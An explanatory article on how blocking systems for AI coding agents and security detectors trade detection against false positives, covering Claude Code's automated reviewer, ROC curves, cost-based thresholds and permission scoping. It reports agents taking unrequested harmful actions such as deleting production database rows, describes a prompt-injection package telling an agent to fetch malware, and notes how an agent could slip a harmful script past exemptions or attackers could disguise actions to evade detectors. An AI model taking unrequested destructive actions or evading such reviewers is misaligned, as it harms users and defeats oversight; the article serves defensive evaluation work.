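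A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, and its difference from the second group wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the results don't support the idea that asking less often is enough to make people pay attention.

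### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live service's database counts as a 7 for severity. The rate of unrequested harm at that level or above was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the reviewer. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

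We can't tell from these percentages which mode is safer per session, because they leave out how often each mode's sessions were flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 30 of every 1,000 with the reviewer. Manual approval would then have 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 and the reviewer 0.72, so the reviewer would look slightly worse. The flag rate could be higher with the reviewer if the systems also flag sessions in which the reviewer stopped something. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may work on riskier projects. The grading model could have made mistakes too.

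Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI, commented on the announcement the day after Anthropic published it. He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. One of his examples is a software package with instructions for the agent to download a second, malicious package before running its tests. He doesn't see how any reviewer could catch this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

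In its earlier post, Anthropic called the reviewer "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully. In the August announcement, it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

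## How does raising the detection rate raise the false positive rate?

When an operator lowers a blocking system's threshold to catch more harmful actions, the system blocks everything it blocked before, plus some additional actions. Some of these are usually harmless, so the false positive rate rises along with the detection rate.

The two rates rise together because harmful and harmless actions overlap in the information available to the system. A system that receives only an agent's command, and not the user's request, gives the same deletion command the same score whether or not the user authorised it, so no threshold can separate the two cases. A reviewer that also receives the request can sometimes distinguish them, but that is an improvement to the detector rather than a change in its threshold.

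### The ROC curve

Write s for an action's score and t for the threshold. The two rates at that threshold are:

FPR = P(s > t | harmless)

Detection rate = P(s > t | harmful)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a harmless action scores above the threshold, and the detection rate is the probability that a harmful action does. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these rates for every threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the system blocks nothing, to the top right corner, where it blocks everything. A system that blocked at random would follow the diagonal between these corners, because it would block equal shares of harmful and harmless actions.

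Changing the threshold moves the system along its ROC curve, which raises or lowers the detection rate and the FPR together. Raising the detection rate without raising the FPR requires a better detector, one with a higher curve.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a result that shows how high the curve can go. Let x be everything the system sees about an action, f₁(x) the probability of seeing x when the action is harmful, and f₀(x) the probability of seeing it when the action is harmless. The likelihood ratio is:

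L(x) = f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x)

Suppose the FPR may be at most α. The Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the system should block an action when L(x) > k, with k chosen so that:

P(L(x) > k | harmless) = α

No other rule that uses the same information can catch a larger share of harmful actions without exceeding a false positive rate of α. If many actions have a likelihood ratio of exactly k, the system may have to block a random portion of them to reach that rate.

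To see why the lemma makes sense, suppose a system has to keep its FPR below a limit. One kind of command makes up 5% of harmful actions and 0.01% of harmless ones, so blocking it adds 5 percentage points to the detection rate and only 0.01 to the FPR, a ratio of 500. Another kind makes up 10% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, a ratio of 10. The system should block the first kind before the second because it adds more detection for the same increase in FPR. As the system moves on to kinds with lower ratios, each extra point of detection adds more wrong blocks, so the best possible ROC curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

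The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the base rate. The odds that an action is harmful are the odds before the system examined it multiplied by L(x), so a fraud model that estimated probabilities perfectly would rank payments in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Real systems have to estimate f₀ and f₁ from past examples, so their curves generally fall below the best possible one.

### An example with normal scores

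Suppose the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution, and those of harmful actions follow another with the same spread but a mean d = 3 standard deviations higher. A higher score then means a higher likelihood ratio, so blocking everything above a threshold is the best possible rule. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the harmless mean, the detection rate is Φ(d − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

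| FPR | Threshold t | Detection rate, means 3 apart | Detection rate, means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 96% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% | 61% |

When the mean scores of harmful and harmless actions are three standard deviations apart, the system catches three quarters of harmful actions at an FPR of 1%, but fewer than half at 0.1%. Among 100,000 actions of which 100 are harmful, it would catch 75 harmful actions and wrongly block about 1,000 harmless ones at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, it would catch 46 and wrongly block about 100.

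Catching the last few harmful actions raises the false positive rate (FPR) especially sharply. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would raise the FPR from 4.3% to 25%. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a detector that looks for malicious code in software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. The detector caught 90% of malicious packages at an FPR of 10%, and 96% at an FPR of 30%.

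The table's third column describes the old detector, and the last column describes a better one. If a vendor announces that its detection rate has risen from 46% to 82%, it may have improved the detector and kept the FPR at 0.1%, or it may have lowered the old detector's threshold until the FPR reached 1.8%. Customers can't tell which from the detection rate alone.

Researchers can show that one detector is better than another by comparing their detection rates at the same FPR. *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026) does this for a macOS malware detector that uses details specific to Mac programs. The detector caught 99.50% of malware at an FPR of 1%, which the paper calls a 50.03% improvement over earlier detectors at the same FPR. The earlier detectors caught about 49% if that figure means percentage points, or about 66% if it means a relative gain.

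*PromptShield* (2025) moved the threshold of PromptGuard, an existing prompt injection detector. At the default threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of injections with a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.9%. Raising the threshold until the FPR was at most 1% cut detection to 12.8%. PromptGuard's makers had reported 71% detection at 1% FPR on their own data, so the tradeoff between detection and false positives can differ greatly between datasets. The *PromptShield* researchers also proposed a rival detector, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in PromptGuard.

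### Why a good overall score can hide poor detection

Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The detector with means three apart has an AUC of 0.98, even though it misses more than half of harmful actions at an FPR of 0.1%.

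The AUC gives little weight to low false positive rates because they take up little of the horizontal axis. FPRs below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught nothing at an FPR of 1% or lower could still have an AUC of 0.99.

Two detectors with the same AUC can also perform very differently. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) makes this point about malware detectors. If the harmful scores in our example were instead twice as spread out as the harmless ones, with a mean 4.74 higher, the AUC would still be 0.98, but the system would catch 80% of harmful actions at an FPR of 0.1%, up from 46%.

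The AUC is still useful when nobody has to set a threshold. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) recommends it for ranking a backlog of files so that analysts see the likeliest malware first. A blocking system needs a threshold because it has to decide on every action, and its detection rate at most other thresholds doesn't matter to its users.

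*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) tested a malware detector on 606,000 recent files, half of them malicious. The detector caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and the area under its ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.99. The paper then replaced the malware with about 6,300 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. The AUC fell only to 0.954, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, fell from 0.997 to 0.572.

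Part of that drop comes from the lower base rate, since only about 2% of the files in the second test were malicious, but the base rate can't explain most of the drop. Another test included 2,709 files from malware families that the detector hadn't seen in training. Fewer than 1% of all the files in that test were malicious, yet the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.899. The files that had evaded antivirus products were evidently much harder to detect.

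Accuracy can hide failures too, even when the test set contains plenty of malware. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained and tested an Android malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the detector missed about four times as much malware. The published precision implies that the FPR also roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.6%. The first detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

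Some studies report accuracy without an FPR. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes one in which the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro classified Windows programs with 80.1% accuracy. If half the programs were malicious, the FPR could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is low if either is low. The score depends heavily on the share of test examples that are harmful. In the example with means three apart, a researcher whose test set was half harmful would get the highest F1, 0.93, at an FPR of about 7%. Among 100,000 actions of which 100 were harmful, the same threshold would block about 7,300 harmless actions and 94 harmful ones, and the F1 would be about 0.02.

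F1 is more informative if researchers fix the FPR first. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files and, where possible, sets each threshold to give an FPR of 1%. Differences in F1 between those detectors then mostly reflect how much malware they catch. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* uses a simpler measure, the detection rate at 1% FPR.

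### Measures for low false positive rates

Malware researchers now commonly report the detection rate at a fixed FPR. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) uses FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, while *SEED* (2026) tracks detection over time at FPRs from 10% down to 0.01%. The measure is easy to understand, but each result applies only at the chosen FPR. Joyce and colleagues say that many malware detection tasks require an FPR below 0.1%, so a result at 1% may not help someone choosing a product very much.

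Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a chosen limit. Dividing it by that limit gives the average detection rate over the range. For FPRs up to 1%, the average is 63% in the example with means three apart and 90% in the example with means four apart, although their ordinary AUCs are almost the same, at 0.983 and 0.998. Partial AUC can still hide poor detection at the lowest FPRs, because nine tenths of the range from zero to 1% lies above 0.1%.

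Arp and colleagues recommend drawing ROC curves only up to false positive rates that people could handle in practice, and calculating the area under the curve only up to that limit. They also recommend reporting precision and the detection rate, as long as attacks don't make up an unrealistically large share of the test data. More than half of the 30 security papers they reviewed used unsuitable performance measures for at least part of their evaluation.

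*LeakBoost* (2026) also argues for partial AUC, alongside the detection rate at a low FPR, and treats the full AUC as supplementary. It studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in an AI model's training data. A false positive here is a record that the attacker wrongly believes was in the training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), an influential paper from the same field, recommends plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes, where each tenfold change in the FPR takes up the same width. On an ordinary horizontal axis 10 centimetres long, all FPRs below 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the one from 10% to 100%. The paper also suggests reporting the detection rate at an FPR of 0.1% or 0.001%. At an FPR of 0.1%, one existing attack identified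 none of the training records, which is worse than guessing at random.

All of these measures share a weakness, which is that researchers usually read them off the test results after the fact. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, and the FPR may then turn out higher than intended. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) proposes a score that penalises this:

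C = detection rate − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) ÷ target FPR

If a detector catches 90% of malware but has an FPR of 0.15% when the target was 0.1%, its FPR is 50% above the target, so its score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An FPR below the target does not raise the score. The penalty is severe, and a very low FPR is hard to measure without many harmless examples.

### A network detector at two false positive rates

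Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, show how much the detection rate can change between FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. They built a deliberately simple detector, GIDS-Lite, which scores network events by how unusual the connection between two machines is. The table shows its results and average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) on four datasets.

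| Data | Average precision | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI-2017, scripted attacks in a laboratory | 0.980 | 94% | under 4% |
| LANL, attacks by a human test team | 0.510 | 62% | 34% |
| Campus, scripted attacks added to an organisation's traffic | 0.322 | 9% | under 4% |
| OpTC, a simulated company network | 0.993 | 0% | 0% |

GIDS-Lite had its highest average precision on OpTC, where it detected no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. This was possible because 97.6% of the events in that test were attacks, so even random scores would have produced an average precision of about 0.976. At the threshold Zhao and Hassan's procedure selected, the detector flagged 59% of OpTC's harmless events.

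The results also show that detection at one FPR can be a poor predictor of detection at another. If scores followed the two equal bell curves of the earlier example, 62% detection at 1% FPR would imply about 32% at 0.1%, close to the 34% that GIDS-Lite achieved on LANL. On CI-2017, 94% at 1% would imply about 79% at 0.1%, but the detector caught less than 4%. A small group of harmless events, at least one in 1,000, must have scored higher than nearly all the attacks. A customer therefore can't infer from a vendor's result at 1% how the product would perform at 0.1%.

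### Attackers and fixed rules

An ROC curve describes a detector's performance against a particular set of harmful actions, so the curve can change when attackers change what they do. Suppose the attackers in the example disguise their actions well enough to reduce the distance between the means from three standard deviations to two. At the threshold for a 1% FPR, the detection rate falls from 75% to 37%. The FPR stays at 1% because harmless actions haven't changed, so an operator who monitored only wrong blocks wouldn't notice the drop. Restoring the detection rate to 75% would raise the FPR to about 9%.

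Zhao and Hassan tested such disguises on three published intrusion detectors, each with the four datasets. In four of the 12 combinations, the detector flagged no attack events even without a disguise. In six of the other eight, adding at most 20 ordinary-looking connections around an attack event hid every event the detector had flagged. In one combination, the disguise never worked. Choosing the connections required detailed knowledge of the detector, so most attackers would probably find this harder than the researchers did. Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers assume attackers will adapt to the specific system they face.

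Some blocking systems have no threshold to adjust. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) describes YARA, a tool that checks files for patterns found in known malware. A file either matches a rule or it doesn't, so each rule has one FPR and one detection rate, plotted as a single point on the graph. Some of the detectors Ponte and colleagues tested also have no threshold to adjust. They decide by a majority vote among many judgements of the same file, and changing how the votes count could invalidate the mathematical guarantee that small alterations to a file won't change the verdict.

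A detector can be at one extreme of the tradeoff between detection and false positives. *MalTool* (2026) tested detectors on malicious tools for AI agents. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus products, flagged none of the harmless tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones.

To compare a fixed rule with a scoring system fairly, you need the scoring system's detection rate at the rule's FPR. The scoring system with means three standard deviations apart catches 75% of harmful actions at an FPR of 1%, but only about 29% at 0.02%. A rule that catches 30% at an FPR of 0.02% therefore performs about as well as that system at the same FPR, though it may look much worse if compared with the 75% figure.

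Operators can still adjust a collection of rules by adding or removing some, or by changing how many must match before the system blocks an action. Joyce and colleagues labeled their files in a similar way, counting a file as malicious only if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it. Operators can also adjust a yes-or-no AI reviewer by changing its instructions, as the two stages of Claude Code's reviewer show. But they can't predict the new FPR from the instructions, so they have to run the reviewer on harmless actions again to measure it.

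## Where should the threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on how much harm each wrong block and each miss causes, and on how often harmful actions occur. An operator who can estimate all three can calculate which false positive rate (FPR) leads to the least total harm. That rate is sometimes far below 0.1% and sometimes well above 1%.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a system estimates that an action is harmful with probability q. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong block and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the action is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. Allowing the action has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

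q > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful action and blocking a harmless one are equally bad, the system should block any action that is more likely to be harmful than not. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to a 1 in 101 chance of harm, so the system should block some actions that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general threshold that also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. He remarks that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate.

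The rule needs accurate probabilities, which many detectors don't produce. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan recommends finding their threshold by experiment. An operator can do that with the ROC curve. If p is the base rate, the expected cost per action at any operating point is:

(1 − p) × FPR × C_FP + p × (1 − detection rate) × C_FN

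Lowering the threshold reduces the total cost as long as the ROC curve is steeper than:

(1 − p) × C_FP ÷ (p × C_FN)

The best operating point is where the slope of the curve has fallen to this value.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply this reasoning to intrusion detectors. They argue that buyers should compare detectors by expected cost rather than by the area under the ROC curve or the false alarm rate. They also consider Axelsson's required false alarm rate incomplete. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use the slope formula to draw lines of equal cost on the ROC graph, so an operator can see how the best point moves when the costs or the base rate change.

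### The best false positive rate at different costs

The table shows the best operating point at four cost ratios for the earlier detector, whose harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions three standard deviations apart. It also shows the expected results for a million actions, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in wrong blocks | Best FPR | Detection rate | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked |
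|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007% | 21% | 72 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.12% | 49% | 1,200 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 77% | 11,700 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 93% | 66,800 | 93 |

Whether a very low FPR is right therefore depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a wrong block. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm, the system should wrongly block one harmless action in 15, even though only about one block in 700 will then stop a harmful action. Keeping the FPR at 0.12% would make the total harm almost four times as high, because the system would miss 51 harmful actions instead of seven.

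A system with too high an FPR can be worse than no system. If one miss does as much harm as 100 wrong blocks, allowing everything does as much harm as 10,000 wrong blocks per million actions. The best threshold reduces that to about 6,300, but a threshold with an FPR of 6.7% raises it to about 67,000.

The base rate matters as much as the harm errors cause, because the slope formula multiplies p by C_FN. If harmful actions became one-tenth as common, the best threshold would change almost exactly as if each miss did one-tenth as much harm.

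Ulvila and Gaffney work through an example with a detector modelled on Columbia's entry in the 1998 DARPA evaluation, which had 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 network sessions in a day. They assume that failing to respond to an intrusion is 500 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. The best of their five settings then has an FPR of 0.015% and a detection rate of 72%, or about 99 false alarms a day and 31 of the 43 intrusions caught. It is also the loosest of the five, so an even looser setting might have been better.

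With the same cost ratio, the same detector would be useful only if the proportion of sessions that were intrusions fell between about one in 15 million and one in 140. If intrusions were rarer, it would be best to ignore every alarm, and if they were more common, it would be best to treat every session as an intrusion.

### A fixed budget of wrong blocks

Security teams often start instead from the number of false alarms they can handle. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) built a detector for emails that trick a particular organisation's staff into entering their passwords on a fake website. They worked with the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose security team wanted to spend no more than minutes a day on false alarms. The researchers aimed for about ten false alarms a day.

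The laboratory's logs contained about 370 million emails from nearly four years, or roughly 263,000 a day, so ten false alarms a day is a false positive rate of about 0.004%. A rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms over a period when the laboratory knew of fewer than ten successful attacks. Ho and colleagues' detector raised fewer than ten alerts a day on average, and an analyst could check a month's worth in 15 minutes. It found six of the seven successful attack campaigns the laboratory already knew about, and two that were previously unknown.

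This budget was for alerts, but a budget for a blocking system would have to count interruptions. Suppose a company accepts one wrong block per developer per week, and each developer's AI agents send 500 harmless actions a day to a reviewer. Over five working days, that is one wrong block in 2,500 harmless actions, or a false positive rate of 0.04%.

A budget makes sense when people with limited time must review every case. The expected-cost rule gives every wrong block the same weight, but an analyst who can check ten alarms a day may never get to the eleventh. A budget is also easier to monitor, because an operator can count blocks every day without knowing the base rate. The expected-cost rule suits systems in which the harms from separate errors add up, such as card payments or a coding agent that retries after a wrong block.

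Every budget for wrong blocks also implies a judgment about how many wrong blocks are as bad as one missed harmful action. With the detector in the table, a budget of 100 wrong blocks per million actions gives an FPR of 0.01% and a detection rate of 24%. At that threshold, catching one more harmful action would mean about 13 more wrong blocks. If missing a harmful action is worse than 13 wrong blocks, the budget is too small.

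Cárdenas and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Operators who receive more false alarms than they can handle can raise the assumed cost of a false alarm until the number is manageable. If the best operating point then produces no alarms, the detector isn't good enough for its environment, and the organisation needs more staff or a better detector.

A fixed budget has its own weaknesses. If traffic doubles, the FPR has to halve, so the system will catch a smaller share of attacks. If the budget limits all alerts rather than only the false ones, a large attack can also use it up when the team needs more alerts.

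### Uncertain costs

The most obvious objection to the expected-cost rule is that the costs are guesses. Ulvila and Gaffney acknowledge that companies rarely share such figures, and suggest estimating the cost of a false alarm from the steps staff would take in response and any slowdown for users during the investigation. The cost of a miss includes the damage an intruder does before anyone notices and the work of restoring the system. Industry surveys can give a range, but Ulvila and Gaffney prefer an organisation's own records.

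*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes a fuller calculation that expresses labour, computing resources and attack damage in dollars and accounts for how they accumulate over time. This makes the assumptions easier to check, but the result is only as reliable as the estimates behind it.

A rough guess at the ratio is sometimes good enough. Suppose a miss in the example above does as much harm as 1,000 wrong blocks. An operator who guesses 100 ends up with about 50% more total harm than necessary, and one who guesses 10,000 ends up with about twice as much as necessary. Both still do better than they would with no system. But if the true ratio is 100 and the operator guesses 1,000, the total harm is about 40% higher than if the system blocked nothing. Operators should try several plausible ratios before choosing a threshold, and check whether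 the system is worth having at each of them.

### Whose costs count

The party that sets the threshold may not bear the cost of both errors. Elkan gives an example from a bank's point of view. Refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%.

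If the bank bore only 28.3% of the loss, the average share for US debit card issuers in the Federal Reserve's 2023 figures, the same calculation would raise the threshold to 11.7%. The bank would then approve many payments that it would refuse if it covered the whole loss. But the $20 is only what an annoyed customer costs the bank. A traveller who can't pay for a hotel room may lose far more, and a bank that ignores this will refuse too many payments.

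Coding agents have a similar problem. Wrongly blocking a command delays the developer, but wrongly allowing one that deletes a company's customer records harms the customers too. A developer who considers only their own time will choose a threshold that is too lenient. The formula works just as well when it includes everyone's losses, but someone has to decide to include them.

### Attackers who adapt

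The expected-cost rule also treats the base rate and the ROC curve as fixed, although attackers can change both. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, argue that this makes ordinary risk calculations incomplete, and recommend game theory because it models how each side responds to the other. Cárdenas and colleagues note that intruders can attack more or less often, disguise their attacks, or send harmless traffic designed to set off false alarms. The last tactic is especially effective against a team that can investigate only a fixed number of alarms.

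They solve this by choosing a range for each quantity that an attacker might influence, then finding the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss. They expect the worst case will usually be the highest base rate in the range. If a miss is as bad as 100 wrong blocks, an operator who expects one harmful action in 10,000 but wants to be ready for one in 1,000 would raise the FPR in our example from 0.12% to 1.2%.

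The result depends heavily on how wide the range is. If attackers could choose any base rate from zero to 100%, the method would give an FPR of about 37%, which hardly anyone would tolerate. Cárdenas and colleagues admit that the limits on attackers' ability to evade detection or cause false alarms are hard to estimate, so the method replaces one set of guesses with another. With this method, though, the operator at least has to consider what happens when the original guesses are wrong.

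### Different thresholds for different actions

A single threshold for every action is rarely the best choice, because wrongly allowing some actions does much more harm than wrongly allowing others. Deleting a file that has a backup might take someone ten minutes to fix, while deleting the only copy of a database might lose a company weeks of work. If a wrong block wastes one minute in both cases, the system should block the file deletion when the probability of harm is above 9%. If deleting the database would lose 10,000 minutes of work, the system should block that deletion when the probability of harm is above 0.01%.

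The amount at stake can change the threshold even for the same type of action. With the costs in Elkan's example, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is above 40%, compared with 3.8% for a $1,000 payment.

The threshold should also depend on whether someone can undo the block. Removing a critical Windows file, as McAfee's antivirus program did in 2010, should require much stronger evidence than stopping an ordinary application from starting, because the user can start the application again once the vendor has corrected the mistake. Ulvila and Gaffney similarly point out that, in intrusion detection, the harm from a false alarm depends on whether the response is to filter some traffic, change what the system logs or disconnect a machine.

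### Holding doubtful actions for a person

A system with two thresholds can allow the least suspicious actions, block the most suspicious and hold the rest for a person to review. Suppose a wrong block costs $20, a missed harmful action costs $2,000 and a review costs $2. If the reviewer is always right, holding an action is cheaper than allowing it when the probability of harm is above 0.1%, and cheaper than blocking it when the probability is below 90%. Without a reviewer, blocking is cheaper than allowing when the probability is above about 1%.

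However, the width of this middle band depends on the reviewer. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer caught that few, holding would be the best option only between about 0.7% and 1.0%, even if the reviewer never refused a harmless action. The band also disappears if a review is more of a burden than a wrong block, as it may be when a coding agent can recover from the block with a single retry.

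### Waiting for repeated signals

A system can also wait for more evidence instead of asking a person. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a check flags 90% of attackers and 1% of ordinary users. After one flag, the probability that the user is an attacker is 0.9%. If the errors are independent, it rises to 45% after two flags and 99% after three. If missing an attacker does as much harm as 100 wrong blocks, the system should block when the probability exceeds about 1%, which happens at the second flag.

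*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2008) calculates how long a company should wait before acting on an intrusion signal. Because the best policy is difficult to implement, the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, the simpler policy behaved much like the best one and did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, which presumably act after a fixed number of signals.

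Waiting before blocking lets an intruder keep doing damage, so it works best against attacks that develop gradually and is useless against a single command that deletes a database. Assuming that false positives are independent is also optimistic, because they probably cluster.

Waiting can make sense even if the detector never makes a mistake. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes a simple model with three system states and three possible responses. In this model, resetting the system occasionally is sometimes better in the long run than responding midway through an intrusion, depending on how attacks develop and how well the responses work.

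### A study of permissions for AI agents

Companies often give an AI agent every permission an employee in the same role might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that uses each task's description to predict which permissions the agent will need and grants only those. A wrong block here means withholding a permission the task requires.

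The study used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. On 100 of the tasks, it compared RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan had trained on the other 500, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples. The system granted the riskiest permissions only if the model's confidence that the task needed them was at least 70%. The cutoff was 50% for medium-risk permissions and 30% for the least risky.

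| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that lost a needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks that received an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Average excess risk per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Each unneeded permission adds one, two or three points to excess risk, depending on how risky it is. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large when the system only logs what it would have withheld, because the model's mistakes then don't stop any tasks. He prefers Haiku, despite the added risk, when the system withholds permissions and the company needs tasks to finish reliably.

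The expected-cost rule explains why the preference changes. With these results, Haiku is the better choice if a task losing a needed permission is worse than about five points of excess risk, the amount added by wrongly granting one high-risk and one medium-risk permission. In logging mode, a lost permission does not harm the task, so RoBERTa-large is the better choice. This slightly understates the burden of logging, since someone still has to read the false entries.

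Noyan decided in advance that a system was ready for use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and its average precision in granting permissions was at least 0.90. None of the six sets of cutoffs met both conditions with either model. Lowering Haiku's cutoffs to 50%, 30% and 10% reduced the share of tasks that lost a needed permission only from 11% to 10%, and raised the excess risk from 1.12 to 2.88.

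With only 100 test tasks, the gap between 21% and 11% is ten tasks, so it could be quite different in a larger test. All the tasks were legitimate, so the study measured how many unnecessary permissions each model granted, and we don't know how many attacks either would have prevented.

Noyan also examined fixed rules as a fallback in case an attacker bypassed the model. When an agent held two permissions that would be dangerous together, such as reading a database and sending web requests, the rules removed one. In three departments, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks, 57 in all, because the agents held both permissions by default. Only one of those tasks needed both. A system that blocked an agent only if it had used one permission and then tried to use the other would in principle have allowed the remaining 56, although Noyan hasn't tested one yet.

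## How can a system block fewer harmless actions without missing many more harmful ones?

Raising a blocking system's threshold reduces wrong blocks but lets more harmful actions through. Operators can instead exempt actions that could do little damage, give the system more information, check flagged actions a second time, or test a new rule before enforcing it. They can also make wrong blocks easier to recover from. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which an automated reviewer replaces permission prompts, uses most of these methods, and Anthropic has published error rates for it.

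### Exempting low-risk actions

A system can't wrongly block an action it never reviews. Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions into three tiers, and only the third reaches the reviewer:

- The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, plus any commands the user has chosen to always allow.
- The second covers edits to files inside the project folder. These can do damage, but the user can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
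- The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project, and handing work to another agent.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 harmless actions and its reviewer has a false positive rate of 0.4%. Reviewing all of them would produce 400 wrong blocks, while reviewing only the riskiest 10,000 would produce 40 at the same rate. The detection rate falls only if some harmful actions skip review. If 5% of harmful actions did, a reviewer that catches 83% of the harmful actions it reviews would catch 79% of the total.

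Claude Code's published FPR of 0.4% may already include some of this benefit. Anthropic's post doesn't make clear whether the tool calls used to measure that rate included exempt actions such as file reads. If they did, the FPR among actions that reach the reviewer would be higher than 0.4%.

Overly broad exemptions remove the protection. When someone turns on auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one allowing every Python command, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete. File edits are also exempt, so an agent could write a harmful script into the project and then try to run it. The reviewer still checks the shell command that runs the script and is instructed to judge what the script does.

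Codex exempts actions from review mostly through its sandbox, where nearly 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot ran without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer in Codex, advises users who see too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox first, rather than make the reviewer approve more. It recommends exempting specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of everything that starts with "python".

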